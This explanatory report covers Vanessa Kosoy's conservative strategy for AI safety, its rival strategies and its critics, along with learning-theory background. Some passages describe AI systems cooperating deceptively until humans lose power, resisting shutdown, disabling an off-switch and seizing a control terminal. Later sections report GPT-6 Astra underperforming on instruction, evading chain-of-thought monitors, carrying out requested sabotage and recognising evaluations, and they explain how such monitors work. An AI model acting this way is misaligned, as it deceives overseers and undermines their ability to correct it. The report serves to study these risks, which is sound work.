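# The conservative strategy for AI safety, its rivals and its critics

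## What is the conservative strategy, and who proposed it?

The conservative strategy for AI safety is to stop work on making AI more capable, as far as possible, while researchers develop a mathematical theory of intelligent agents and test it in low-risk experiments. They would build powerful AI only once the theory had held up. Vanessa Kosoy named the strategy and compared it with three rivals in *AI Alignment Metastrategy* (2023), a short post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place.

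Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. The people in this debate worry mostly about aligning transformative AI, which is AI powerful enough to change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. With most technologies, engineers discover flaws when something fails, and then fix them. Some researchers fear that if a transformative system were misaligned, engineers would have no chance to fix it after it failed.

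One reason is that some damage is permanent. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) describe setting an AI system's goal as a game played in rounds. The designers write a reward, the system acts to collect it, and the designers see what they got wrong and write a better one. If a factory robot wrecks an expensive machine in the first round, a better reward in the second does not bring the machine back. The paper also notes that a system that collects no reward while it is off has an incentive to avoid shutdown, and so to avoid correction.

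Kosoy adds a case in which nothing seems wrong until very late. In it, AI systems go along with human wishes because they can tell that people still have power over them. People hand over the economy gradually, and each step goes well, until the systems no longer need anyone's consent. The overseers would have learned almost nothing about that last step from years of good behaviour. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. Some expect weaker systems to fail first, visibly and with limited harm, so that developers can experiment and improve their methods before the stakes become so high.

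### The five steps and the three rivals

Kosoy separates two kinds of plan. An alignment strategy is a broad approach to the technical problem itself. One example is value learning, in which the AI system works out from evidence what people want and then pursues it. Another is handing alignment research over to AI systems. Kosoy concedes that the line between a broad approach and a detailed solution is somewhat arbitrary. A metastrategy is a plan for arriving at a working technical solution in time. Two people might both favour value learning and still disagree about whether to halt other AI development while they work it out. This report uses "strategy" for both kinds of plan.

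In plain words, the conservative strategy runs as follows:

1. Stop all work on AI capabilities outside the programme, as far as possible.
2. Develop the mathematical theory of intelligent agents until it supports alignment methods that researchers can propose with high confidence. Ideally, take the problems in such an order that results useful for building more capable AI come as late as possible.
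3. Design and run experiments that test the theory and do as little harm as possible if the theory, or one of its assumptions, turns out to be false.
4. If the experiments reveal problems, go back to the theory.
5. Otherwise move on to slightly more ambitious experiments, and continue in this way until an AI defense system is ready to deploy.

An AI defense system is anything that prevents or disables unaligned transformative AI. Kosoy prefers this term to the older "pivotal act", which Yudkowsky illustrated with an AI that melts all the world's advanced computer chips. Her term leaves open what form the protection would take. Halting other people's work provides time, but the plan must end with someone using that time to build an aligned system capable enough to protect against unaligned ones.

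The three rivals differ from this plan in what they would halt and in what they would do with the time:

- Under the incrementalist strategy, developers advance AI capability a step, align the new system, check the result and repeat; Kosoy takes this to be roughly what the more safety-conscious AI companies present as their plan.
- Indefinite postponement, her "butlerian" strategy, means never building transformative AI, or putting it off without a planned end.
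- The human enhancement strategy, which she calls "transhumanist", would halt AI, raise human intelligence substantially and leave the problem to the enhanced people.

Kosoy calls the conservative strategy her favourite and argues for it briefly in the post. She thinks a competent civilization would clearly follow this path, because no other seems to lead to a good long-term outcome without unnecessary risk. She acknowledges that this argument cannot show the strategy is the best choice for people in the actual world, where others may carry on regardless. She calls it suggestive and refers readers elsewhere for the full case. She says the most likely way for the plan to fail is that research nobody managed to stop produces unaligned transformative AI before the defense system is ready. She estimated that step 2 still had a long way to go when she wrote the post.

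### Prosers and Poets

The classification grew out of an argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned about AI for over two decades, had published a long list of reasons to expect catastrophe. Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, replied with a list of the points on which he agreed and disagreed. LessWrong users reassess older posts every year, and Kosoy wrote a critical review of Christiano's reply as part of that process. She published it on 27 December 2023, according to her author page.

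In the review, Kosoy split the field into two camps. "Prosers" take their name from prosaic alignment, the attempt to align AI built with present machine-learning methods, without first finding a new theory of intelligence. They tend to be more optimistic, and they put more weight on reproducing problems in the laboratory and improving designs by trial and error. They also tend to expect a "slow takeoff", in which capabilities rise smoothly and each advance spreads through the economy before the next one builds on it. "Poets" tend to be more pessimistic and to expect a "fast takeoff", in which capabilities jump suddenly. They value theory more and would like to solve problems on paper before they appear in working systems. (Slow and fast describe the shape of the curve, not how soon transformative AI arrives.) Kosoy took Christiano as the representative Proser and counted herself a Poet.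 She added that almost nobody is a purist, and she hoped the names were silly enough to keep the two groups from becoming hostile tribes.

Kosoy spent most of the review criticising prosaic alignment as a technical approach. She argued, for instance, that training might produce a system with goals nobody specified, and that researchers do not understand well how deep learning generalises beyond its training data. Near the end she turned to the conduct of the whole field. She imagined a company that plans to set off a supernova near the solar system and promises to steer the blast away from Earth, although nobody understands the theory and smaller trials have already burned places they should not have. She concluded that people should stop advancing AI capabilities and think long and hard first, because they could still learn a great deal from theory and from experiments on known algorithms.

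That is an early version of the conservative strategy. Kosoy published *AI Alignment Metastrategy* on 31 December, four days after the review, and opened it by saying that her earlier account of the plan behind prosaic alignment had been "too sloppy". In the new post she tries to correct that account, and contrasts the plan with the others.

Kosoy's later post sorts plans by what people would do and in what order, whereas the review had sorted people into "Prosers" and "Poets". Each of those labels combines a mood, a forecast and a taste in research, which people do not always hold together. Kosoy, for example, thought a fast takeoff fairly plausible, yet she expected transformative AI later than either Christiano or Yudkowsky did, because she thought the AI of 2023 lacked several key abilities that humans have. The later post also lists Yudkowsky separately, as the advocate of human enhancement.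 The review had put him among the Poets, a label he rejected. One dimension of the old scheme remains, since Kosoy remarks that most of these plans lie on a continuum, according to how far and for how long their supporters hope to stop irresponsible AI research, with indefinite postponement at the extreme end.

### Who Kosoy is

Kosoy works on learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what a learner can infer from data and how much data it needs. As of May 2026, her profile lists her as research lead at CORAL, director of AI research at the Israeli organisation ALTER, and doctoral student at the Technion in Haifa. She describes her doctoral research as the same work she does for CORAL and ALTER.

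MIRI's team page listed Kosoy as a research associate, alongside her job as an algorithm engineer at Epicycle Technologies. She disclosed on the forum that she received funding from MIRI but was not an employee and had no knowledge of its internal work, so describing her as "formerly at MIRI" can be misleading. The connection matters to the history of the idea because MIRI was for years the best-known organization working on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals and reasoning are.

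CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, is a small group. Kosoy described it in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an application for money to hire a third researcher. She named the team as herself and Alex Appel, and put the past year's spending at about $400,000, from sources that included MIRI and the British government's research agency ARIA. The application raised nothing on the site where it was posted, but ALTER (2026) reports in its mid-year update that Kosoy and her team have funding until about the end of 2027. ALTER also says that their work is now largely separate from its own, which is mostly AI policy and standards.

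The group aims to develop a theory that researchers could use to analyse the dangers of unaligned agents rigorously, and to prove that an alignment method works under clearly stated assumptions. Developing such a theory is step 2 of the conservative strategy, so Kosoy is recommending a plan whose central part is her own research programme, or something close to it. She is open about this, and it is not an argument against the plan, but it is a reason to assess her confidence in the theory separately from her case for caution. A reader could accept either one and reject the other.

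### Other things people call "conservative"

The word invites confusion, because writers on AI use it in several unrelated ways.

Some writers use "conservative" in the political or social sense. In August 2025, David Manheim and a co-author published the post *A Conservative Vision For AI Alignment*. They define conservatives as people who generally want to keep social rules as they are, and they argue that disagreement and the limits people impose on one another are part of what gives life meaning. In their view, an aligned AI should help communities maintain their norms and handle their disputes, rather than eliminate every conflict. Their argument is about what AI should do once people can control it, while Kosoy's strategy, which a progressive could easily adopt, is about how to reach that point. *Making a conservative case for alignment* uses the word in its party-political sense, for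 arguments aimed at Republican lawmakers in the United States. The American Mind's *A Conservative Approach to AGI* is about defending tradition and human culture against technological ambition, though its title could be mistaken for one of Kosoy's.

Forecasters call an estimate of AI's effects "conservative" when it is modest. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* warns that such estimates can lead away from conservative decisions. Someone who predicts small effects may feel free to press ahead, while a cautious decision-maker declines to stake the future on that prediction. Kosoy uses "conservative" in the sense of cautious decisions.

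The meaning closest to hers, and the easiest to confuse with it, is caution in the behaviour of a single AI system. The Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, has a topic page on it called *Conservatism (AI)*. The simplest form of this caution applies to concepts. A system told that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category might guess that the category is "all odd numbers". *Conservative concept* calls "all odd numbers between 3 and 19" the more conservative guess because it extends less far beyond the examples.

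Turner and colleagues apply the idea to actions. Their agent pursues its main reward but is penalized for any action that changes how well it could pursue a set of other rewards, compared with doing nothing. Permanently wedging a crate into a corner would affect many possible goals, so the penalty is large. The other rewards can be random, and in small simulated worlds as few as five were enough to make the agent avoid side effects. However, the simplest version disabled its off-switch in one test, because the penalty compared outcomes only one step ahead and the benefit of disabling the switch came later.

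In more recent work, the system asks for help. The agent in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) turns to a human mentor when it recognises that a situation is unfamiliar, so it need not learn by trial which actions are disastrous. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves a result for a related design in which mentors take over the exploratory actions. The agent's "regret", its total shortfall against the best mentor, grows more slowly than time, so the average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero. *SIGMA* (2026) includes written guidelines for similar caution, under which a model should accept a worse expected outcome in exchange for lower variance wherever the consequences might be irreversible.

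Kosoy's strategy is based on the same idea, that people can recover from some errors and not from others. But hers is a rule for laboratories and governments, and neither kind of caution requires the other. For example, a company that follows the incrementalist strategy can train very cautious systems and release a more capable one every few months. The two kinds of caution overlap in CORAL's research, where one of the problems Kosoy lists for her theory is how an agent should deal with "traps", her word for dangerous, irreversible events.

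## What would carrying it out involve?

Kosoy describes each of the five steps in a sentence or two. Most of the detail about how to carry out the strategy comes from her research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda.

### Step 1: stopping other work

The halt in step 1 has to last as long as the other steps take. Kosoy calls for regulation of irresponsible developers, but she does not say which authority would enforce the halt or how inspectors would tell research that advances capabilities from research that does not. She also leaves open who would count as part of the programme. This matters because researchers would have to train some AI systems for the experiments in step 3, and a ban without exceptions would stop them too.

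Kosoy expects some groups to ignore the halt, so she wants results with direct capability applications to come last. She thinks theory is less dangerous to leak than a working design, because a careless group usually needs further work to turn a theorem into a running system. But some theorems would still help such a group a great deal. Suppose the programme needs ten results, and one of them would let anyone train a capable agent with a hundredth of the usual data. If the theorists publish that result in the first year, every group that ignores the halt can use it before the other nine results and the work on safety are finished.

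### Step 2: the theory

Kosoy set out the programme in a long status report, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). She wants a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, and she starts from AIXI, an idealised agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that might be producing its observations. It gives a program of *n* bits a weight of about 2^−*n*, so that simpler explanations count for more, and it adjusts the weights as observations come in. It then takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Kosoy sees five main problems with AIXI as a theory of real agents:

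1. **Computation.** No computer can run AIXI, and the obvious cut-down versions are still far too slow.
2. **Guarantees.** AIXI does as well as possible on average over all the worlds it considers. That does not settle how well it does in any particular world, such as ours.
3. **Values.** AIXI's goal depends only on what it observes, whereas people care about things they never observe, such as how many people have malaria.
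4. **Viewpoint.** AIXI's hypotheses describe the agent's own inputs. Physicists look for simple laws about particles and fields, and those laws would become horribly complicated if someone rewrote them as predictions about colours on a retina.
5. **Recognising agents.** A theory of ideal agents does not tell researchers which real systems are agents, or what those systems want. An AI system that learns human values would need to know this about humans.

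Kosoy considers the foundational work finished when researchers have "fairly good solutions" to these five problems and to any others that emerge. Step 2 also requires high confidence in the resulting alignment methods, but she does not quantify that confidence or say who must have it.

Kosoy argues that if researchers can prove a design is aligned in some mathematical model, they no longer have to trust a long chain of informal reasoning and can concentrate on whether the model's assumptions are true. She compares this with cryptography, where a provably secure protocol does not help someone who uses a birthday as a password. Some critics doubt that such a theory is possible, and she replies that a competent civilization would at least make a serious attempt before trying anything else.

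The rule about leaving capability results until last has affected her priorities. She thinks current deep-learning systems may already approximate the kind of learner she is looking for, so a rigorous theory of deep learning could help. She gives it low priority, partly because many academics already work on it and partly because a breakthrough might have major implications for capabilities. She writes that anyone who takes it up should have the discipline to self-censor.

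But the rule is hard to keep. In her funding application, Kosoy listed among CORAL's main current interests "compositional learning theory", the study of how a learner can exploit the way the world breaks down into parts. She wrote that it would explain how algorithms can manage with exponentially less data and computation, and that it might lead to new algorithms able to compete with deep learning. That would be a capability result, and CORAL is working on it early because the first of the five problems seems to require it. The word "ideally" in step 2 allows for this, but the order of work then offers less protection than the rule suggests.

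### What a guarantee looks like

Much of the agenda consists of proving regret bounds, which limit how much worse a learner can do than the best option in some comparison set. Hedge, a standard algorithm from learning theory, is a simple example. Suppose a forecaster must follow one of 1,000 experts in each of 10,000 rounds, and after each round learns every expert's loss, a number between 0 and 1. Hedge starts by giving all the experts equal weight. In each round it picks one at random in proportion to the weights. Once the losses are known, it multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small positive number called the learning rate, so experts who keep doing badly soon have almost no influence.

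The proof tracks the total weight. Every loss the forecaster expects to suffer pushes the total down, while the best expert's own weight sets a floor under it. Comparing the two gives, for *N* experts and *T* rounds:

expected regret ≤ (ln *N*)/η + η*T*/8

The first term is the price of not knowing at the start which expert is best, and the second is the price of reacting to each round's results. The sum is smallest when η = √(8 ln *N* / *T*), which is about 0.074 here. Each term then comes to about 93, and the bound becomes:

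√(*T*/2 × ln *N*) = √(5,000 × 6.91) ≈ 186

So whatever the losses are, the forecaster's expected total loss is at most about 186 more than the best expert's, or under 2% a round. Over a million rounds the bound would be about 1,860, or under 0.2% a round, so the algorithm learns in the sense that the bound on its extra loss per round shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

The guarantee is only relative to the best expert, however. If the best of the 1,000 experts loses 9,000 over the 10,000 rounds, Hedge may lose 9,186 and still satisfy the bound. To guarantee a good result in absolute terms, a researcher has to show that the comparison set contains a good expert.

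The bound also assumes that no choice in one round affects what is possible in the next. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives an example where this assumption fails. In one world, action A leads to a bad state forever and action B to a good one. In another world, the effects are reversed. Suppose the good state gives a reward of 1 per round and the bad state gives 0. Over 10,000 rounds, an agent that cannot tell the worlds apart and chooses A with probability *p* has an expected regret of 10,000*p* in the first world and 10,000(1 − *p*) in the second. At least one of these is 5,000 or more, whatever *p* is, and this minimum grows in proportion to the number of rounds. No algorithm can guarantee a lower regret, because the only way to find out which action is the trap is to take one of them.

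In online training, developers keep training a system on the situations it meets. According to *Learning Theory*, a list of open problems from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), this provides only an average-case regret bound, so the system can still make single errors, and in some settings one error could cause large-scale harm. One open question on the list is whether developers could apply similar techniques to the actions a system is considering, before it takes any of them.

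*The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, by an agent-foundations researcher, describes the same difficulty in reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward. In some environments, exploring enough to guarantee the best long-run behaviour requires catastrophic mistakes. Humans mostly avoid fatal experiments because evolution gave them pain and disgust. The researcher worries that a superintelligent system would have instincts for its own survival but would not recognise damaging people's means of correcting it as a catastrophic mistake.

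One of Kosoy's two main ideas for dealing with traps is to start from actions that people already know to be safe, and let the agent use them to discover others. The guarantee then compares the agent with the best it could do using only actions that it can discover to be safe this way. With a rich set of hypotheses, though, the agent can identify new safe actions only approximately.

Her other idea is the "metacognitive" agent, which can run programs internally and learn from their outputs. Most calculations do no harm, so the agent can learn a great deal about mathematics by trial and error. It can then use what it learns to plan more carefully in the outside world, where errors may be permanent. But Kosoy notes that if an agent assumes calculation is always harmless, it might simulate a malicious agent that escapes the simulation.

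### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A Bayesian agent starts with a set of hypotheses, each of which gives exact probabilities for what will happen, and shifts its belief towards those that predict well. Guarantees for such agents usually assume that one of the hypotheses is true. Learning theorists call a setting "nonrealizable" when none of them is. A real agent's setting is very likely to be nonrealizable, because the world is more complicated than any hypothesis the agent can calculate with. The world also contains other agents, and if Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while Bob is simulating Alice, the calculation never ends.

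Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Appel, responds to this problem by letting a hypothesis leave parts of the world unspecified. In the simplest version, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The set is convex, which means that any mixture of two members is also a member. The agent judges each plan by its lowest expected reward over the set and picks the plan for which this minimum is highest. Kosoy describes this as a game against an opponent called Murphy, who chooses whichever member of the set is worst for the agent.

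For example, suppose an agent believes only that the chance of rain each day lies somewhere between 30% and 60%. It can choose either a ticket that pays 1 if it rains or a guaranteed payment of 0.4. In the worst case the ticket is worth 0.3, so the agent takes the payment. A Bayesian who settled on 45% would take the ticket. If the ticket were the only option, the infra-Bayesian agent could still count on an expected payoff of at least 0.3 a day, even if the weather followed a pattern far too complicated for it to model. This requires only that the true environment lie somewhere in the set, and a simple set can contain very complicated environments.

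Sets of this kind, called credal sets, are older than Kosoy's work. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains that infra-Bayesian hypotheses differ from them by attaching an extra number, or offset, to each probability component. Roughly, the offset tracks value in outcomes that the agent's observations have since ruled out, so that a plan that looked best at the start still looks best later.

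An agent that follows the worst-case rule can be too pessimistic. If it allows for too many possibilities, it will turn down good opportunities, and a guarantee about the worst case is of little use when the worst case is terrible. Kosoy has conjectured that a few reasonable axioms single out the worst-case rule. She says a proof would do much to settle whether it is the right one.

CORAL's results so far are for simpler settings than the one the strategy needs. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy studied an infra-Bayesian version of the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and its choices have no lasting effects. She gave an algorithm and proved upper limits on its regret, as well as lower limits showing how much regret must grow as some features of the problem grow.

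In April 2025 Kosoy announced a more general paper with Appel as first author. As Kosoy summarises it, their framework covers decisions where the agent knows only that the probabilities of the outcomes lie in a convex set. It extends a theory of regret that she calls nearly universal for "episodic" reinforcement learning, where the world resets after each attempt. The resets remove the permanent mistakes that worry her most. She has also worked on "ambiguous online learning", in which a learner may give several answers when it cannot narrow them down to one.

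This leaves a gap between the theorems and usable systems. AISI lists as an open question whether anyone can find hypotheses that favour simple explanations and still let an agent plan in a reasonable amount of computing time. It cites Kosoy's work as a starting point. The aim is guarantees for agents that could run on the most powerful existing hardware.

### From a theory of agents to an aligned one

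Solving the five problems would give researchers a theory of agents, but they would still need a design for an aligned one. Kosoy's candidate in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* is physicalist superimitation (PSI), which she earlier called PreDCA. A superimitator takes another agent's way of behaving as input and pursues that agent's goals much more effectively. An ordinary imitator of a weak chess player would play weak chess, while a superimitator would work out that the player wants to win and would play better.

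The AI system would consider many hypotheses about the universe. Within each one, it would do the following:

1. Find all the agents.
2. Pick out the user, and discard the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one.
3. Infer the user's utility function, a numerical score for how much the user values each outcome.

It would then choose the course of action with the highest expected score across all the remaining hypotheses.

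To find agents, PSI relies on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a framework in which a hypothesis about the universe specifies which computations the universe is running. To tell which of these computations are agents, Kosoy proposes a measure that is high when a simple goal and simple beliefs would explain why a computation's behaviour is effective. Any behaviour achieves the goal of behaving in exactly that way, but that goal takes as long to describe as the behaviour, so it does not raise the measure.

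To pick out the user, Kosoy imagines that the AI system starts up in a room with one person, who reads its output on a screen while it watches through a camera. The two then affect each other more directly than the system affects anyone else. The system would adopt the goals the person had before it could influence them, so it would gain nothing by changing the person. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* warns that if the designers simply define the user as whoever controls a certain terminal, the machine can seize the terminal and become its own user. If the mathematics can express Kosoy's definition precisely, it would avoid this problem because it depends on the start of the system's history.

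In 2023, Kosoy called PSI informal and fairly speculative, and said that the case for a theory of agents was much stronger than the case for PSI in particular. One serious flaw was that the physicalist framework could not represent a user's wish that a computation not run. For instance, if a user hated the idea of a computer simulating someone in pain, the system would ignore that preference. She later proposed a solution to this flaw, which she described as by far the biggest problem with the framework.

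By 2026 Kosoy was writing about computational superimitation (COSI). This is probably a renamed or revised PSI, judging by the word "superimitation" in both names and the fact that PSI already treated the universe as something that runs computations. The details may have changed.

### Steps 3 to 5: testing and scaling up

The tests in step 3 check whether the theory is right, so they have to be safe even if it is wrong. Suppose a theorem implies that a certain agent will never disable its off-switch. Researchers who test this by giving the agent control of a power grid are safe only if the theorem applies. If they instead put a weak version of the agent in a small simulated world on an isolated computer, they are safe even if the theorem doesn't apply, because the agent can do little damage there.

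The problem that sends researchers back to theory in step 4 could be an error in a proof, an assumption that does not hold in the real world, or a software fault that engineers might be able to fix without new theory. Kosoy does not distinguish between these cases in her short description. She also does not say how many successful tests researchers need before they try a more ambitious one, or how much more ambitious it may be.

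In her 2023 plan for PSI, Kosoy expects a lot of mathematics to come before anyone builds a full system. Researchers would turn the informal proposal into a toy model with completely unrealistic assumptions, then gradually replace those assumptions. Even the "semi-realistic" stage might describe a system that people could build only in a utopia, such as a world where capability research had stopped and they had 100 years to get the AI running. Researchers would also have to answer questions outside computer science on which the design or its guarantees depend. They could formally check the final system's code against the theorems, or they could build a system that follows the theory only loosely and argue that the differences do not matter. The looser version would have to rely more on experiments.

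Kosoy does not specify what the AI defense system at the end of the loop would do, who would control it, or how powerful it would have to be, so nobody can yet say how ambitious the last experiment must be. Testing in small steps also becomes less informative towards the end, because a system able to stop everyone else's unaligned AI would be dangerous if misaligned, and no harmless experiment can fully reproduce its deployment. Kosoy answers that theory and experiment together let researchers extrapolate to new scales much more reliably than experiment alone, and the last and largest step would depend on that being true.

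### When CORAL would build superintelligence

The researcher who wrote *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* feared that very few people understand COSI's assumptions well enough to question them. The post expressed the hope that Kosoy and Appel would not decide on their own that they had specified alignment properly, and then try to build a superintelligence. Kosoy replied in 2026 on behalf of herself and CORAL, adding that Appel might have his own view. She hopes that CORAL will build superintelligence based on COSI, or on something that develops from it, when four conditions hold:

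- The theory is far more developed than it is now.
- Researchers have validated its assumptions in theory. They have reduced them to a simple and intuitive core, worked out in detail what follows from them, and connected them to other fields such as physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology.
- Researchers have validated the assumptions in practice, by building scaled-down models and studying them with interpretability tools, which show what is going on inside an AI system. The tools would themselves come out of the theory.
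- There is no time for stronger validation, because other projects are about to produce unaligned superintelligence and refuse to coordinate on a pause.

The third condition gives step 3 some content, since small models limit the damage if the theory is wrong. But it also brings back some of the circularity that step 3 should avoid. Tools derived from a mistaken theory may contain the same mistake, and a model could pass the inspection for that reason. Researchers would need an independent way to check the tools.

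The fourth condition is about the rest of the world, so her answer depends on whether the halt in step 1 succeeds. If the halt fails, CORAL would go ahead with less validation than it would like, provided it had met the other three conditions. If rival projects get close to superintelligence before CORAL has met those three, CORAL may not build under the conditions, and the strategy has failed in the way Kosoy warned about in 2023. If the halt succeeds, as the conservative strategy intends, the fourth condition never holds, and the list sets no standard for how much validation would be enough.

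Kosoy has also answered the charge that CORAL might act unilaterally. She says it wants thoughtful criticism from other researchers and will openly support a global moratorium that would apply to CORAL too. Without a moratorium, she does not commit to waiting for a worldwide academic consensus, which she expects never to come. She names no outside body to decide whether CORAL has met its own conditions, so without a moratorium CORAL would judge this itself.

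## How does it compare with building AI and aligning it step by step?

The incrementalist strategy is the most important rival in practice, because the leading AI companies describe their own work in roughly these terms. Kosoy sets it out as a loop:

1. Find an advance in AI capability by any means, including trial and error.
2. Work out how to align the new design, preferring methods that should still work on more capable ones.
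3. Check the alignment with experiments and interpretability tools.
4. If the check fails, go back to step 2.
5. If current capabilities allow it, deploy an AI defense system.
6. Go back to step 1.

Under both strategies, researchers run tests and go back when a test fails. When testing begins, incrementalists already have a capable system that nobody fully understands, and they try to align it. Followers of the conservative strategy start with a theory that predicts how a system will behave, and they build a weak version to check the prediction.

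### The case for learning by doing

Christiano gave the best-known defence of learning from weaker systems in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the list that Kosoy later reviewed. He accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first "critical" try, the first time a failure would be irrecoverable, but he thinks they can learn from experiments and failures before then. Researchers already have toy models of alignment failures, standards for interpretability they cannot yet meet, and theoretical questions they cannot yet answer. They can even study deception in advance. A deceptive system would hide its other faults from its developers, but if researchers solve deception, they can go on to study those faults.

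Christiano also expects AI systems to help with alignment research. Systems that can make small contributions, such as suggesting ideas and spotting problems, should arrive well before systems that can double the pace of AI research, and by then AI should be speeding up alignment research too. People would have to judge what the systems propose, but he thinks checking research is much easier than producing it in almost every field. He doubts that step 5 needs one decisive act. Aligned systems could reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and taking up opportunities that an unaligned system would have used to grow.

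But Christiano concedes that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure will not force them to solve it in time. He also concedes that no current plan has a particularly high chance of working without a lot of revision, and he would prefer a clearer plan further in advance. He thinks all this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions and only slightly harder for scientists. His argument is therefore much stronger support for the claim that incrementalism can work than for the claim that companies will carry it out well.

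People at AI companies make a similar case. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer in *No, alignment isn't solved* that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. Seb Krier of Google DeepMind has pointed out that step 2 no longer starts from nothing, because language models learn from human writing and pick up some understanding of what people value. AlphaGo Zero, an earlier system, learned Go by playing millions of games against itself, and nobody knew how to teach human values to a system of that kind.

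Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough, compares alignment to building bridges, where engineers use what they learn from one collapse to build the next bridge. He thinks developers can recover from many failures because no single new model will be able to overpower everyone else. Leike is more guarded, saying in the same article that alignment is still on "easy mode" because today's models are not really superhuman. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it could not assume progress in alignment would keep pace with capability, and that it would slow or stop work on any system it could not sufficiently safeguard.

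### Capabilities leak

A capability discovered in step 1 may spread before anyone has finished steps 2 and 3. Kosoy argues that this threatens even the ideal version of the plan. Unless the developer keeps each advance secret until the round is over, or governments stop everyone else from building on it, careless groups will add further advances to a design that nobody can yet align. She compares the step-by-step plan to gain-of-function research, in which virologists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. The conservative strategy has this problem too, but to a lesser degree if she is right that theorems are harder to exploit than working designs.

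In 2023 she thought companies fell far short of the ideal. They published many technical details and did not select employees for outstanding trustworthiness. Employees could take what they knew to a rival, and a company could not easily find out if someone had broken a confidentiality agreement. She also doubted that the companies' cybersecurity was very good.

An incrementalist can reply that careful developers do not have to stay ahead forever, because their aligned systems can strengthen the world's defences before careless groups catch up. Alignment methods can also spread, and a careless group that copies a design might copy its safeguards too, if they are easy enough to adopt.

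How well this works depends on the size of the lead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. Anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards, so a careful developer in the lead has about four months before anyone can run a comparable system without them. Rivals may catch up by using leaked secrets, making the same discoveries independently, or training their models on the leader's outputs (distillation), but the developer has the same four months in each case.

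In late September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour in tests. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), a replacement followed nearly two months later. That one return to step 2 took up about half of the four-month lead, even though OpenAI had already found the faults it was fixing. If a new design needed a new method of alignment, the repair could easily take longer than the whole lead.

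Kosoy's account of company security is partly out of date. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra in September, lists encryption for saved copies of the model and stricter isolation of the systems it runs on. But these measures do little to stop rivals from making the same discoveries themselves. The four-month lag is also a problem for the conservative strategy, because the groups four months behind are among those that would have to stop.

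### Nobody can measure alignment reliably

Step 3 requires developers to tell whether a system is aligned. Kosoy suspects that company executives will be drawn to an economic test, in which a system counts as aligned if it follows its designers' wishes closely enough to be a profitable product. A system that cooperates only while people still have power over it would pass that test for years.

Even well-intentioned developers would have trouble telling whether a system is aligned. It might deliberately appear aligned because that serves its goals. Or, without any deception, developers might select a system that behaves well wherever they look, but for reasons that lead it to behave very differently elsewhere. Kosoy concludes that developers need tools that can detect any unintended motive before they can complete even one round of the loop. They also need to know that the tools work, which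 she thinks requires either a theory or another reliable method of measurement.

She complained that companies in 2023 seemed to use only the economic test. They patched faults as well as they could and kept advancing without a general solution to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

The best reply to the question about tools comes from experiments on "model organisms", models in which researchers produce a known form of misalignment to study it. Because they know what is wrong with the model, they can check whether a detection method finds it. Garriga-Alonso cites detectors that caught deception in one such model by reading its internal activity. These experiments give researchers some evidence about their tools without a general theory of agents, although a tool that finds planted faults may still miss faults that arise in other ways.

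Companies now measure their models' misbehaviour as well as their sales. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a serious alarm within 30 minutes. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

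Much of this monitoring relies on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI found that Astra's is harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to underperform on purpose without being caught, it succeeded. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage that testers had requested. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages in innocent-looking text. Most of these findings come from tests in which people instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they provide little evidence about whether it tends to do so uninstructed.

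The trend continued with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, and that it showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had already found such signs in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. A model that recognises a test may behave better there than in use, which makes a good score harder to interpret. Mowshowitz infers that if a new model only matches the old one's alignment scores, developers are probably losing ground.

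However, Forkast also reports that monitors which look only at a model's actions did better on GPT-6 Astra than on Sol, so developers may be able to rely less on the written reasoning. But these monitors can catch only actions that look suspicious, and in research or advice a harmful action may look like an honest mistake.

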